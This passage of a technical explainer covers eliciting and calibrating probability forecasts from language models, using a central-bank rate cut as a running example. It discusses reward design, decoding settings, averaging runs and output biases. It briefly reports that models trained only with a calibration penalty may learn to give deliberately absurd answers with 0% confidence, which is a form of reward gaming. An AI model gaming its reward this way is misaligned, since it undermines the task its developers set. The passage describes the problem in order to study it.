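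These results are good evidence that the stated number includes something the token probabilities don't, and that this extra part is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a similar result. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did, but it still improved predictions of abstention. The extra part is harder to identify, because a model that was sincerely mistaken about some of its answers would also give them high confidence and then commit to them. Kumaran notes that a subjective estimate can match the truth poorly and still count as confidence, and he doesn't claim that stated confidence contains no information about correctness.

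The finding is also weaker for models that reason before answering, because their token probabilities contain little information once the reasoning has settled the answer. In four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make for such models, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token probability did.

His questions weren't about future events, and forecasting an event differs from rating one's own answer. A model that writes "30%" for a rate cut may be entirely willing to commit to that forecast. His results therefore apply most directly when a model first predicts "cut" and then states its confidence. They apply less clearly when the user asks only for the probability of a cut.

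### Rewarding an answer together with its probability

Kumaran suggests that ordinary post-training may reward numbers that suit a cautious or confident style without tying them to correctness. Damani and colleagues tried to tie them together. Their reward for an answer with a stated confidence c is

R = a − (c − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier penalty. For a model that believes a cut has a 70% chance, the expected rewards are

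- for "cut" with confidence c: 0.7 − (c − 0.7)² − 0.21 = 0.49 − (c − 0.7)²
- for "no cut" with confidence c: 0.3 − (c − 0.3)² − 0.21 = 0.09 − (c − 0.3)²

The best reply is "cut, 70%", which scores 0.49 on average. Claiming certainty lowers this to 0.40, and "no cut, 30%", though also honest, scores only 0.09. In general, an answer with probability p of being correct scores at most p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right. The incentive to favour the most likely outcome still determines the answer, as it should, but no longer affects the stated probability.

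Both terms are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, "cut, 70%" would receive an average penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0% would receive none. Damani and colleagues warn that models trained only for calibration may learn to give such answers. Replacing the Brier term with the log score would also be unsafe, because an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would then score 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, below the zero for an absurd answer with a confidence of 0%.

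Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to vary how much relevant information the model had. They also trained a version that was rewarded only for correctness and asked it for its confidence afterwards.

| Reward in training | Correct answers | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other question sets |
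|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The base model's written probabilities were far worse than the sampled frequencies that Nakkiran and colleagues measured in models from the same family. If the base model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 93%.

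The model trained only for correctness seems to have written something close to 100% after every answer. Since it was wrong 37% of the time, that would produce an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. It would also explain the model's Brier score of 0.37. The model's reward did not depend on the probability it stated, so training did not discourage this.

Adding the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The reward affected calibration much more than the instructions did. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip that analysis.

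The improvement carried over only partly to other questions. An ECE of 0.21 is better than 0.40 but still large, and on unfamiliar question sets the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than one. On the original questions, the model may have learned, among other things, to notice when a paragraph was missing, which would not help it forecast a rate decision.

### Training on future events

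Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, applied the same score to events. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025. The model has to propose an answer as well as a probability. They found that the score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, so they added a reward for accuracy. This fits the formula, since an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of at most 0.1² = 0.01, while an answer that is certain to be wrong can score 0. An extra point for correct answers raises the 0.01 to 0.11, and the best confidence to state is still 10%. According to Chandak and colleagues, their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025.

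A yes-or-no question doesn't need the correctness term. The question names the event, so the model can't avoid the penalty by proposing something absurd, and the negative Brier score is a sufficient reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with news headlines from before the forecast date. They also trained some versions on 100,000 questions generated by Lightning Rod Labs, the company where several of the researchers work. The table shows the results on 1,265 later questions, with a missing forecast scored as 50%.

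| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Part of the gain comes from combining seven forecasts. A version trained on only the 10,000 market questions, without combining, scored 0.199.

The training procedure can also undo the effect of a proper score. Turtel and colleagues first used the standard Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several replies to a question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. It divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has two forecasts of a cut, 0.7 and 0.9, and the true chance is 0.7. If the bank cuts, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.01, so 0.9 does better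 by 0.08. If it doesn't, they are 0.49 and 0.81, so 0.9 does worse by 0.32. On average, 0.9 does worse by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04, as it should. After the division, however, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The forecast of 0.9 now averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training reinforces it. By the same reasoning, 0.99 would beat 0.9, so training again pushes forecasts towards the mode even though the developer has chosen a proper score.

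The forecasts in the experiment moved in this direction. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of them fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One reply included the conclusion "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

Repeated training on the same questions causes a similar problem. Once a model has seen how a question was resolved, it can memorize the outcome and get the best score by forecasting 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues therefore used each question only once, in chronological order. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that prolonged training can lead to extreme forecasts and suggests stopping early.

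Newer work uses larger models and web search. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic reports that gpt-oss-120b slightly outperformed the leading commercial models after training on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a Brier reward. The model searched the web for evidence during training, with filters to exclude anything published after the forecast date. Its ECE on 265 later questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

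Afifi and colleagues emphasise that the trained model beat every commercial model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But always answering 50% would have scored a slightly better 0.25. The questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded those with a market price below 10% or above 90%, and the models could not see the price. Even so, the result shows that a model can become better calibrated without producing useful forecasts. Training with a proper score rewards a model for giving the probabilities its information supports, and the model seems to have had very little useful information about these questions.

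### What number does "unlikely" stand for?

A model may also answer in words, which the reader then has to convert to a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate each of 11 probability expressions from 0 to 100, ten times per expression, and compared the averages with those from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. They largely agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and disagreed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

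For most other expressions, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96, so the models' numbers average about 5 points higher per word. The gap may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak. If a model calls a rate cut unlikely, a reader who applies the usual human meaning will probably infer a probability a few points lower than the model would give.

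The researchers then tested whether a model's own use of words is consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described it, and in a separate query asked what number that word stood for. They repeated this 150 times for each model. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. A model that uses only a few distinct numbers can't avoid some error, but for GPT-5.5, which used 15 distinct numbers, the unavoidable error was under 2 points.

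| Model | Average round-trip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

If the original number was the true chance of an event, converting it to a word and back with an average error of 4.5 points would add at least 0.045², or 0.002, to the expected Brier score. With Mistral-7B's error, it would add at least 0.073. This conversion therefore loses little accuracy for the better models, but a word from one of the weakest is nearly useless as a probability.

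These tests used isolated words, whose meaning can shift in a sentence. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, where models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement that was true according to the models. "A cut is unlikely" may therefore stand for different numbers depending on how probable a cut by the bank already is according to the model.

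With enough settled questions, one can count how often a model is right when it uses each expression, instead of relying on the expression's usual meaning. If 20% of the events that a particular model calls "unlikely" have happened, then "unlikely" means 20% for that model. Tian and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-4. When they converted its expressions to numbers using a survey of 123 people, its calibration error on science questions was 0.148. When they used its actual accuracy for each expression on a separate set of questions, the error was 0.028. On TruthfulQA, the error fell from 0.241 to 0.082. The percentage assigned to each expression would need checking again for a new model or a different kind of event.

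## How do decoding settings change the apparent probability?

A model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate decoding rule uses them to pick each token. A user or provider can change the rule's settings without changing the model, so the share of "Yes" answers about the March meeting depends on the settings as well as the model.

The simplest rule, *ancestral sampling*, draws each token with the probability the model gave it. If the model answers in one word and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, about 70% of a large sample of answers will be "Yes". The other common rules change the probabilities before drawing, or choose tokens without any randomness.

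### Temperature, top-k and top-p

*Temperature* is a positive number T by which the software divides every logit before it applies the softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, and the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.84. At T = 2 the formula takes square roots, and the probability of "Yes" falls to about 0.60. T = 1 changes nothing. As T approaches zero, the probability of "Yes" approaches 1. This limit is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token.

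Two other settings delete unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 1 it is greedy decoding, and with k = 2 or more it doesn't change our two-word example. *Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. At p = 0.6, "Yes" reaches the total by itself, so "No" is deleted and every answer is "Yes". At p = 0.75, both words stay and the share of "Yes" answers returns to 70%.

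The settings also interact, because software usually applies temperature before top-p. A top-p of 0.8 would keep both words at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 it would remove "No", because the lower temperature has already raised the probability of "Yes" to 0.84.

Developers have good reasons to use these settings, but the reasons concern the quality of long texts. Aboulalaâ supposes that a model has a 3% chance of picking an implausible token at each step. A reply of 500 tokens would then almost certainly contain at least one, and the model would build the rest of the reply on it. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) cites a comparison of decoding methods on Llama 2 models in which adjusting the temperature usually worked best for translation and code, while no method was clearly best for open-ended writing.

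Someone who knows the temperature can try to undo its effect. At T = 0.5 the odds of "Yes" are the square of the original odds, so taking the square root recovers them. But the result is sensitive to sampling error. If 19 of 20 answers are "Yes", the odds are 19 to 1, and their square root corresponds to a probability of 0.81. With 18 it would be 0.75, and with 20 it would be 1. After greedy decoding, or after top-p has deleted "No", the original odds can't be recovered from the answers.

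### Temperature acts on tokens, not on events

So far each outcome has had one wording. Now suppose the model spreads "Yes" over ten wordings with a probability of 0.07 each, each starting with a different token, while "No" keeps its single wording at 0.30. The total for "Yes" is still 0.70, but the settings now affect it very differently.

| Setting | Share of "Yes", one wording | Share of "Yes", ten wordings |
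|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling (T = 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| T = 2 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 |
| Top-p at 0.6 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Top-k with k = 5 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

At T = 0.5, the weight of each wording of "Yes" falls from 0.07 to 0.07² = 0.0049, so the ten wordings total 0.049, compared with 0.30² = 0.09 for "No". Greedy decoding always answers "No", because 0.30 is higher than 0.07. At T = 1, splitting "Yes" among several wordings distorts the estimate only if each wording is counted separately. At these lower settings, the split changes how often the model answers "Yes" at all, so grouping the answers by meaning afterwards can't correct for it.

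The effect also depends on where the wordings diverge. If all ten begin with "Yes" and differ only afterwards, as in "Yes, probably" and "Yes, I expect so", the first token "Yes" has a probability of 0.7, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.84. The ten complete replies have the same probabilities in both cases before the temperature is lowered, but afterwards the share of "Yes" is 35% in one case and 84% in the other. A user can't predict which way a lower temperature will move a forecast without knowing how the model phrases its replies.

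For the same reason, greedy decoding may not find the most probable reply. Suppose a model replies "No" and stops with probability 0.45, and starts with "It" with probability 0.55. After "It", the model is equally likely to continue with "will" or "won't" and then stop. Greedy decoding starts with "It" and produces a reply with probability 0.275, although "No" has probability 0.45. *Beam search* tracks several partial replies at once to find more probable ones, but the most probable text isn't always desirable. Welleck and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which the most probable output was often empty.

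### After a reasoning chain

After a reasoning chain, the probability of the answer token mostly reflects what that chain argued, so a forecast has to cover the different chains that the model might have written. If a user can see token probabilities, there is a more precise method than counting verdicts. It is to draw K chains, z₁ to z_K, by ancestral sampling, read the probability of "Yes" after each, and average:

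P("Yes" | x) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p("Yes" | x, zₖ)

Averaging the probability of "Yes" across chains of reasoning gives almost the same result as counting answers if the individual probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, but it helps when some chains end in doubt. Suppose half of a model's chains end with a 0.95 probability of "Yes" and the other half with 0.45. The average is 0.70. If the software picks the final token greedily, half of the answers will be "Yes" and the count will be 50%. Sampling the final token gives 70% on average, but for 20 chains the standard error is about 10 percentage points, compared with under 6 for the average of the token probabilities.

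Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this effect in models that answer questions about images. They compared answers with and without reasoning on four sets of questions, drawing ten answers per question. Without reasoning, the token probability of an answer was often among the best measures for separating right answers from wrong ones. With reasoning, it became a worse measure, even where the answers became more accurate. In one example, a model measured a length as 3 inches instead of 2, and its probability for the wrong answer rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it. The reasoning already contains the answer, so the final token mostly repeats it, which the researchers call *implicit answer conditioning*. Longer chains of reasoning tended to go with lower confidence, so their length was not the cause.

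Agreement among the ten answers remained a reliable guide in these tests. But Welch and colleagues mainly measured how well agreement ranked answers, which doesn't show that 14 "Yes" answers out of 20 mean a 70% chance. They also used questions with known answers.

A lower temperature changes which chains the model writes, so the formula for a single token doesn't give the resulting probability of "Yes". As a simplified example with two forks instead of the hundreds in a real chain, suppose 60% of chains open with falling inflation, and 90% of those end in "Yes". The other 40% open with rising wages, and 40% of those end in "Yes". The total probability of "Yes" is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. Applying T = 0.5 to both the opening and the verdict raises the total to about 0.78, while the single-token formula would give 0.84.

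The probability a model states after reasoning likewise depends on that reasoning. For questions with correct answers, *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is correct. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a separate target for each, its expected calibration error on a set of mathematics problems was 52.5% lower than with the best method that used a single confidence.

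The later number may be just as good or better. If only one chain in five finds a decisive report about the central bank, the average gives the best-informed forecast just a fifth of the weight. Averaging makes most sense when the chains have the same evidence and differ in how they happened to weigh it.

### The stated number is also a random draw

Suppose that, when someone asks for the probability of a cut, a model writes "50%" with probability 0.40, "80%" with probability 0.35 and "90%" with probability 0.25. There are several ways to turn this into one forecast. If the true chance is 0.7, they have these expected Brier scores:

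| Forecast | Value | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (the mode) | 50% | 0.250 |
| One random draw | 50%, 80% or 90% | 0.240 |
| Median of the distribution | 80% | 0.220 |
| Mean of the distribution | 70.5% | 0.210 |

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) does worst here because it picks the most common number, although the model writes something much higher 60% of the time. A temperature of zero makes the forecast repeatable only by hiding the spread. Intermediate settings also shift the mean, which is 67.9% at T = 0.5.

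The advantage of the mean over a random draw is not specific to these numbers. Let p be a randomly drawn forecast, m the mean of such draws, and o the outcome, 1 or 0. We can write p − o as (p − m) + (m − o) and square it:

(p − o)² = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − o) + (m − o)²

Now average over the draws. The outcome doesn't depend on which number the model happened to write, so m − o stays fixed, and p − m averages to zero. The middle term disappears, leaving

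average of (p − o)² = (m − o)² + variance of p

A single draw therefore costs more than the mean by exactly the variance of the draws, whether or not the bank cuts. In the example the variance is

0.40 × 0.205² + 0.35 × 0.095² + 0.25 × 0.195² ≈ 0.029

With K independent draws in place of the whole distribution, a K-th of this penalty remains, so five draws already remove 80% of it.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) includes a proof of the same kind for both the Brier score and the log score. The proof relies on both penalties being convex functions of the forecast, so the penalty for the average of several forecasts is never higher than the average of their penalties. Averaging can help a lot under the log score, where one draw of 0% would receive an infinite penalty if the bank then cut.

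The proof compares the mean only with a typical single draw, not with other ways of combining draws. If the true chance of a cut were 0.8, the median would be right and the mean would lose 0.009. The median is also less affected by a failed run. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the mean falls to 86% while the median stays at 95%.

An intermediate option is to average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. This gives about 91% in the case of the failed run and about 74% for the earlier distribution of 50%, 80% and 90%. When the runs agree, the result is further from 50% than the ordinary mean. However, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* points out, the convexity argument does not show that averaging log-odds improves the Brier score, because that score is not convex in the log-odds.

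### Mean and mode in practice

The difference between the mean and the mode can be large in real models. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave models sentences in which a speaker called something "likely" or "doubtful" and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. GPT-4o's average response was about 20 percentage points lower when calculated from its token probabilities at T = 1 than with greedy decoding. The task was to interpret someone else's words, so this doesn't show which number would have been the better forecast, but a 20-point gap would matter in any forecast.

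The most direct comparison of accuracy comes from models that grade texts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had four models judge which of two texts people would prefer, for example by giving each a score from 1 to 9. It compared using the most probable score with using the mean score weighted by token probabilities. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored the texts separately without reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% and lowered its squared error from 0.118 to 0.102.

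Part of this gain comes from breaking ties. The most probable scores for two texts were equal in 17% of GPT-4o's cases on that benchmark, and the mean can still show a slight preference when the modes are tied. This benefit would not carry over to a forecast of one event. The lower squared error is more relevant to such a forecast, because squared error is equivalent to the Brier score when everyone preferred the same text.

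Reasoning removed much of the information that the mean relies on. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's scores on the same benchmark had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 after it. Wang and colleagues used only one greedily decoded chain per judgment, so their average covers the scores that could follow that chain, but not the scores that could follow other chains the model might have written. Reading the probabilities of a reasoning model's final number is therefore a poor substitute for running the model again.

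### Repeated runs on forecasting questions

Averaging repeated runs improves forecasts of real events. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140 and the median had 0.1138, both substantially better than a single run picked at random. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme runs, scored 0.1142, so the three methods performed almost equally well.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much single runs vary. Its forecaster combined GPT-5.1 with the search service Perplexity, and averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. If the runs were independent, this drop of 0.010 is nine tenths of the variance between runs on the same question, so the standard deviation is about 10.5 percentage points. Averaging a thousand runs instead of ten would then lower the score by only about another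 0.001.

This variation can also affect comparisons between models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with different scoring rules on 965 questions. Taking the median of five forecasts generally improved the results and changed some of the rankings. The training method an evaluator prefers could therefore depend on how many times they run each model.

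### Errors that averaging leaves behind

Averaging removes only the differences between draws. If every draw is ten points too high, so is the mean, and the expected Brier score stays 0.01 worse than it could be no matter how many draws one takes. More draws can't supply a fact the model lacks or correct a misreading of the question that it repeats every time.

The consistency tests in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* show both random noise and error that repeats in every run. Probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to one, as should those for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes. If the violations came only from independent noise, averaging ten runs would reduce the squared errors by 90%. Averaging reduced the error for negations by 76%, so most of it was probably noise. It reduced the error for sets of outcomes by only 21%, which suggests most of that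 error was the same in every run.

An earlier experiment shows how a low temperature can make averaging pointless. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested Google's PaLM 2 on questions from the company's internal prediction market. They averaged eight forecasts for each question, but set the temperature to 0.01. They expected the draws to vary when the model gave equal probability to several outputs and to be similar when it favoured one. Even a modest preference would remove the variation, because this temperature raises every probability to the 100th power. With probabilities of 0.40 for "50%" and 0.35 for "80%", the model would become about 630,000 times as likely to write "50%" as "80%". All eight draws would be the same, and their mean would be the greedy answer.

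Their forecasts also shared an error that this kind of averaging could not remove. The probabilities averaged 25% for the events happening and 60% for them not happening, which adds up to about 85% instead of 100%.

### What closed interfaces hide

Many of these calculations need token probabilities, which commercial interfaces often withhold for what Welleck and colleagues say are practical and security reasons. Users of such interfaces can adjust only settings such as the temperature. Some interfaces used to return part of the distribution. In 2024, Belem and colleagues could get the 20 most probable tokens from OpenAI's models. That list would be enough to calculate the exact mean in the example with three numbers, if each number is one token. Without such a list, a user has to estimate the mean from repeated calls, and ten calls would leave a standard error of about 5 percentage points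 in that example.

Default settings can affect how often a model gives each answer. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1.0, which would leave the token probabilities unchanged without truncation. But he describes temperature combined with top-p truncation as the norm in deployed systems, and the companies don't disclose the settings for the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A frequency counted in a chat window may therefore differ from one counted through the programming interface, even for the same model.

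DeepSeek is an exception. Aboulalaâ gives its published settings as T = 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with the same temperature in its web interface. For a one-word answer, these settings would turn an original "Yes" probability of 0.70 into 0.80. They would turn 0.90 into 1, because the temperature raises it above 0.95 and top-p then removes "No". The same would happen to any original probability above about 0.85, so every sampled answer would be "Yes".

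Aboulalaâ also reports that several of the most advanced models now reject any sampling settings other than the defaults. Users of these models can't accidentally make their samples too uniform by changing the settings, but they also can't test how much a result depends on them. They can still ask for a probability several times and average the replies.

If the provider also hides the reasoning text, the average still covers different chains of reasoning, because each call produces a new one, but the user can't tell why the replies differ. If four forecasts are 60% and one is 95%, the model may have found an important report in the 95% run that it missed in the others, which would be a reason to give that run more weight. It may also have misread the question in that run, which would be a reason to use the median.

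## Which output biases can be mistaken for a forecast?

Averaging many replies removes most of the randomness in a model's forecasts, but not the bias. A model may favour an answer because it is a common word, comes third in a list or begins with "Yes". None of these affects whether the central bank will cut interest rates, but the resulting 0.7 for a cut looks the same as one based on news about inflation. One way to detect such an *output bias* is to change something that should not affect the chance of a cut, such as the order of the options, and see whether the number changes.

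### Favourite words and numbers

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model gave heads the higher probability. Adding to the prompt how often the coin landed on heads had little effect on the base models, which mostly still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. For a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time, that is at least 40 percentage points too high. The instruction-tuned versions did somewhat better, especially when the stated chance was 0% or 100%.

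The bias toward "heads" probably comes from the training text. Some of these models have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails". Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data. People have a similar habit. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) cites research in which over 80% of the coin sequences people made up began with heads. The paper also tested models that are now old, including Llama-3, which answered "heads" in all 660 flips at temperatures up to 1.

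Models also choose some numbers more than others when asked for random ones. Gu and colleagues found that they often chose 7 or 42, probably because both are common in training data. Post-training strengthened such a preference in OLMo3-7B, as it had in Qwen3-8B. It raised OLMo3-7B's probability of giving "3" as a random digit from 13% to 69%.

One can test a model's forecast of a coin flip by stating a different chance of heads in the prompt and checking whether the model's probability changes to match. Nobody can state the true chance of a rate cut, but one can replace "cut" and "hold" with "lower" and "keep". If the model's probability changes, the wording accounted for part of it.

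Adding examples to the prompt can reduce a bias or introduce a new one. In the coin study, as few as three example flips made the models much more accurate, but the models gave the latest flips more weight. In the formula that Gupta and colleagues fitted to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, each flip's weight falls by about half with each new flip, so the last flip counts for more than all the earlier ones combined. Someone who puts worked examples before the question about the March meeting should therefore check whether the last example's answer affects the forecast.

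### Labels and positions

Gu and colleagues asked several Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with four options and mark the correct one. The models put the correct answer at C far too often. In another test, the prompt told the models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, each model chose one server so rarely that an attacker targeting it would have succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% if the model had chosen all four equally often.

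A preference for a position can look like a preference for a word. When the options were "left, right, up, down, fire", the models tended to choose "up", which was third. When the researchers reordered them to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models tended to choose "left", which was now third, and "right". Reordering the options exposes this bias, and changing the letters that label them while keeping the order shows whether the letters matter too.

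These tasks asked for a random choice, so the models had no evidence to favour any option. A question about the central bank provides evidence, which may outweigh the effect of an answer's position. The bias probably matters most when the evidence is balanced.

### Is there a bias towards "Yes"?

The evidence doesn't show that models generally favour "Yes", though a model could do so because its post-training rewarded agreeable replies, or because people tend to ask about things they have some reason to expect. *SocietyBench* (2026) found that models were better at denying false events than at confirming true ones. This suggests a bias towards "No", if anything, although false events may just be easier to recognise. PaLM 2's older forecasts also suggest a bias towards "No", because the probabilities for events and their negations added up to less than 100%.

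The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured for each model. This can be done by asking many questions in both forms, then adding the two probabilities of "Yes" for each question and subtracting 1. A positive average indicates a bias towards "Yes", and a negative average indicates a bias towards "No". Consistency tests often square the differences before averaging them, which hides the direction.

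It helps to use more than one form of the opposite question. "Will the bank not cut its rate?" and "Will the bank raise its rate or leave it unchanged?" describe the same event, but only the first contains "not". If the model gives them different probabilities, it may be misreading the negation.

A model's answer can also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests for optimism by keeping a scenario the same and inverting only the question. A bias towards good outcomes would look like a bias towards "Yes" if "Yes" always meant good news, so a careful test would include questions where "Yes" means bad news. The benchmark also varied whether the scenario was about "a person", "you" or "a close friend". This changed the answers by less than two points, so flattery of the user is unlikely to explain the bias.

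### Round numbers and earlier answers

When a model writes its forecast as a number, it may produce one that people often write. For example, "70%" is much more common in ordinary text than "68%". To test for this rounding, one can count the distinct values in its forecasts over many questions, or add a minor piece of news to a question and see whether the forecast ever moves by two or three points.

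Rounding usually worsens a forecast's score only slightly. If the original forecasts are correct and spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest ten points adds an average of 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, to the Brier score. The exception is rounding to 0% or 100%, which can make the log score infinite, as when a model rounds 97% to 100% and the event doesn't happen.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on the answer it has just given. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had GPT-4o classify company news as "(A) positive" or "(B) negative" for the share price and then state its confidence. They repeated the prompt for the same news items, and the answer sometimes changed. The stated confidence was 0.034 higher on average after "A" than after "B".

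Chen and colleagues treat this difference in confidence as a bias because the news was the same, but some difference would be correct. A model that assigns good news a 60% probability should be 60% confident after answering "A" and 40% confident after answering "B". "A" also always meant "positive", so the effect could come from the letter or from the meaning. Swapping the letters would separate the two effects. For a rate decision, asking directly for the probability of a cut, before the model has committed to an answer, avoids the problem.

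### Retreat towards 50%

*AIA Forecaster* describes models as too cautious, giving perhaps 0.6 to an event with a true probability of 0.85, and suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback is the likely cause. In one example, OpenAI's o3 was asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month, and it lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". Another example, a 60% forecast for a rise in a bond index, is less convincing because the index had historically risen in about 61% of months, so the forecast may have been sensible.

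The suggested cause is also uncertain. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the reward models it tested preferred direct answers to answers that expressed uncertainty, whether or not the answers were correct. Training with such reward models should make a model sound more confident. But a reward model could prefer direct wording without scoring "85%" higher than "60%".

Not all models keep their probabilities too close to the middle. Yang and colleagues found small calibration errors for many models on prediction-market events. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models a growing series of coin flips and used the token probability of "heads" as the forecast for the next flip. If 7 of 10 flips are heads and every possible bias of the coin was equally likely at the start, the correct forecast is (1 + 7) / (2 + 10), or about 0.67. Smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while larger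 ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The larger models may have been giving their best guess instead of a probability, since the prompt asked them to "predict the next flip".

Averaging several runs can pull a forecast too close to 0.5, even if the individual runs show no tendency to hedge. Suppose the correct probability is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and each run's error is equally likely to multiply or divide those odds by 7. The forecasts are then about 0.98 and 0.56, and their mean is about 0.77.

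A single forecast of 60% can't show whether a model is biased toward 50%, because the model may know too little to justify a more confident forecast. Detecting the bias requires many resolved questions. If events forecast at 80% happen more than 80% of the time, and events forecast at 20% happen less than 20% of the time, the forecasts are too close to 50%.

### Correcting with the opposite question

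Suppose a model gives 0.70 to "Will the bank cut?" and 0.45 to "Will the bank not cut?" The two should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. The second answer implies a probability of 0.55 for a cut, and the correction takes the average of the two estimates:

½(p + 1 − p′) = ½(0.70 + 1 − 0.45) = 0.625

Here p is the answer to the original question and p′ is the answer to the negated one. Setting the probability of a cut to ½(p + 1 − p′) also makes the answers consistent with the smallest total squared change. If x is the new probability, that total is (x − p)² + (1 − x − p′)², and its derivative is zero at x = ½(p + 1 − p′).

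To see what the correction removes, let q be the correct probability. We can always split the errors in the two answers into a part c that is the same in both and a part d that has opposite signs:

p = q + c + d

p′ = (1 − q) + c − d

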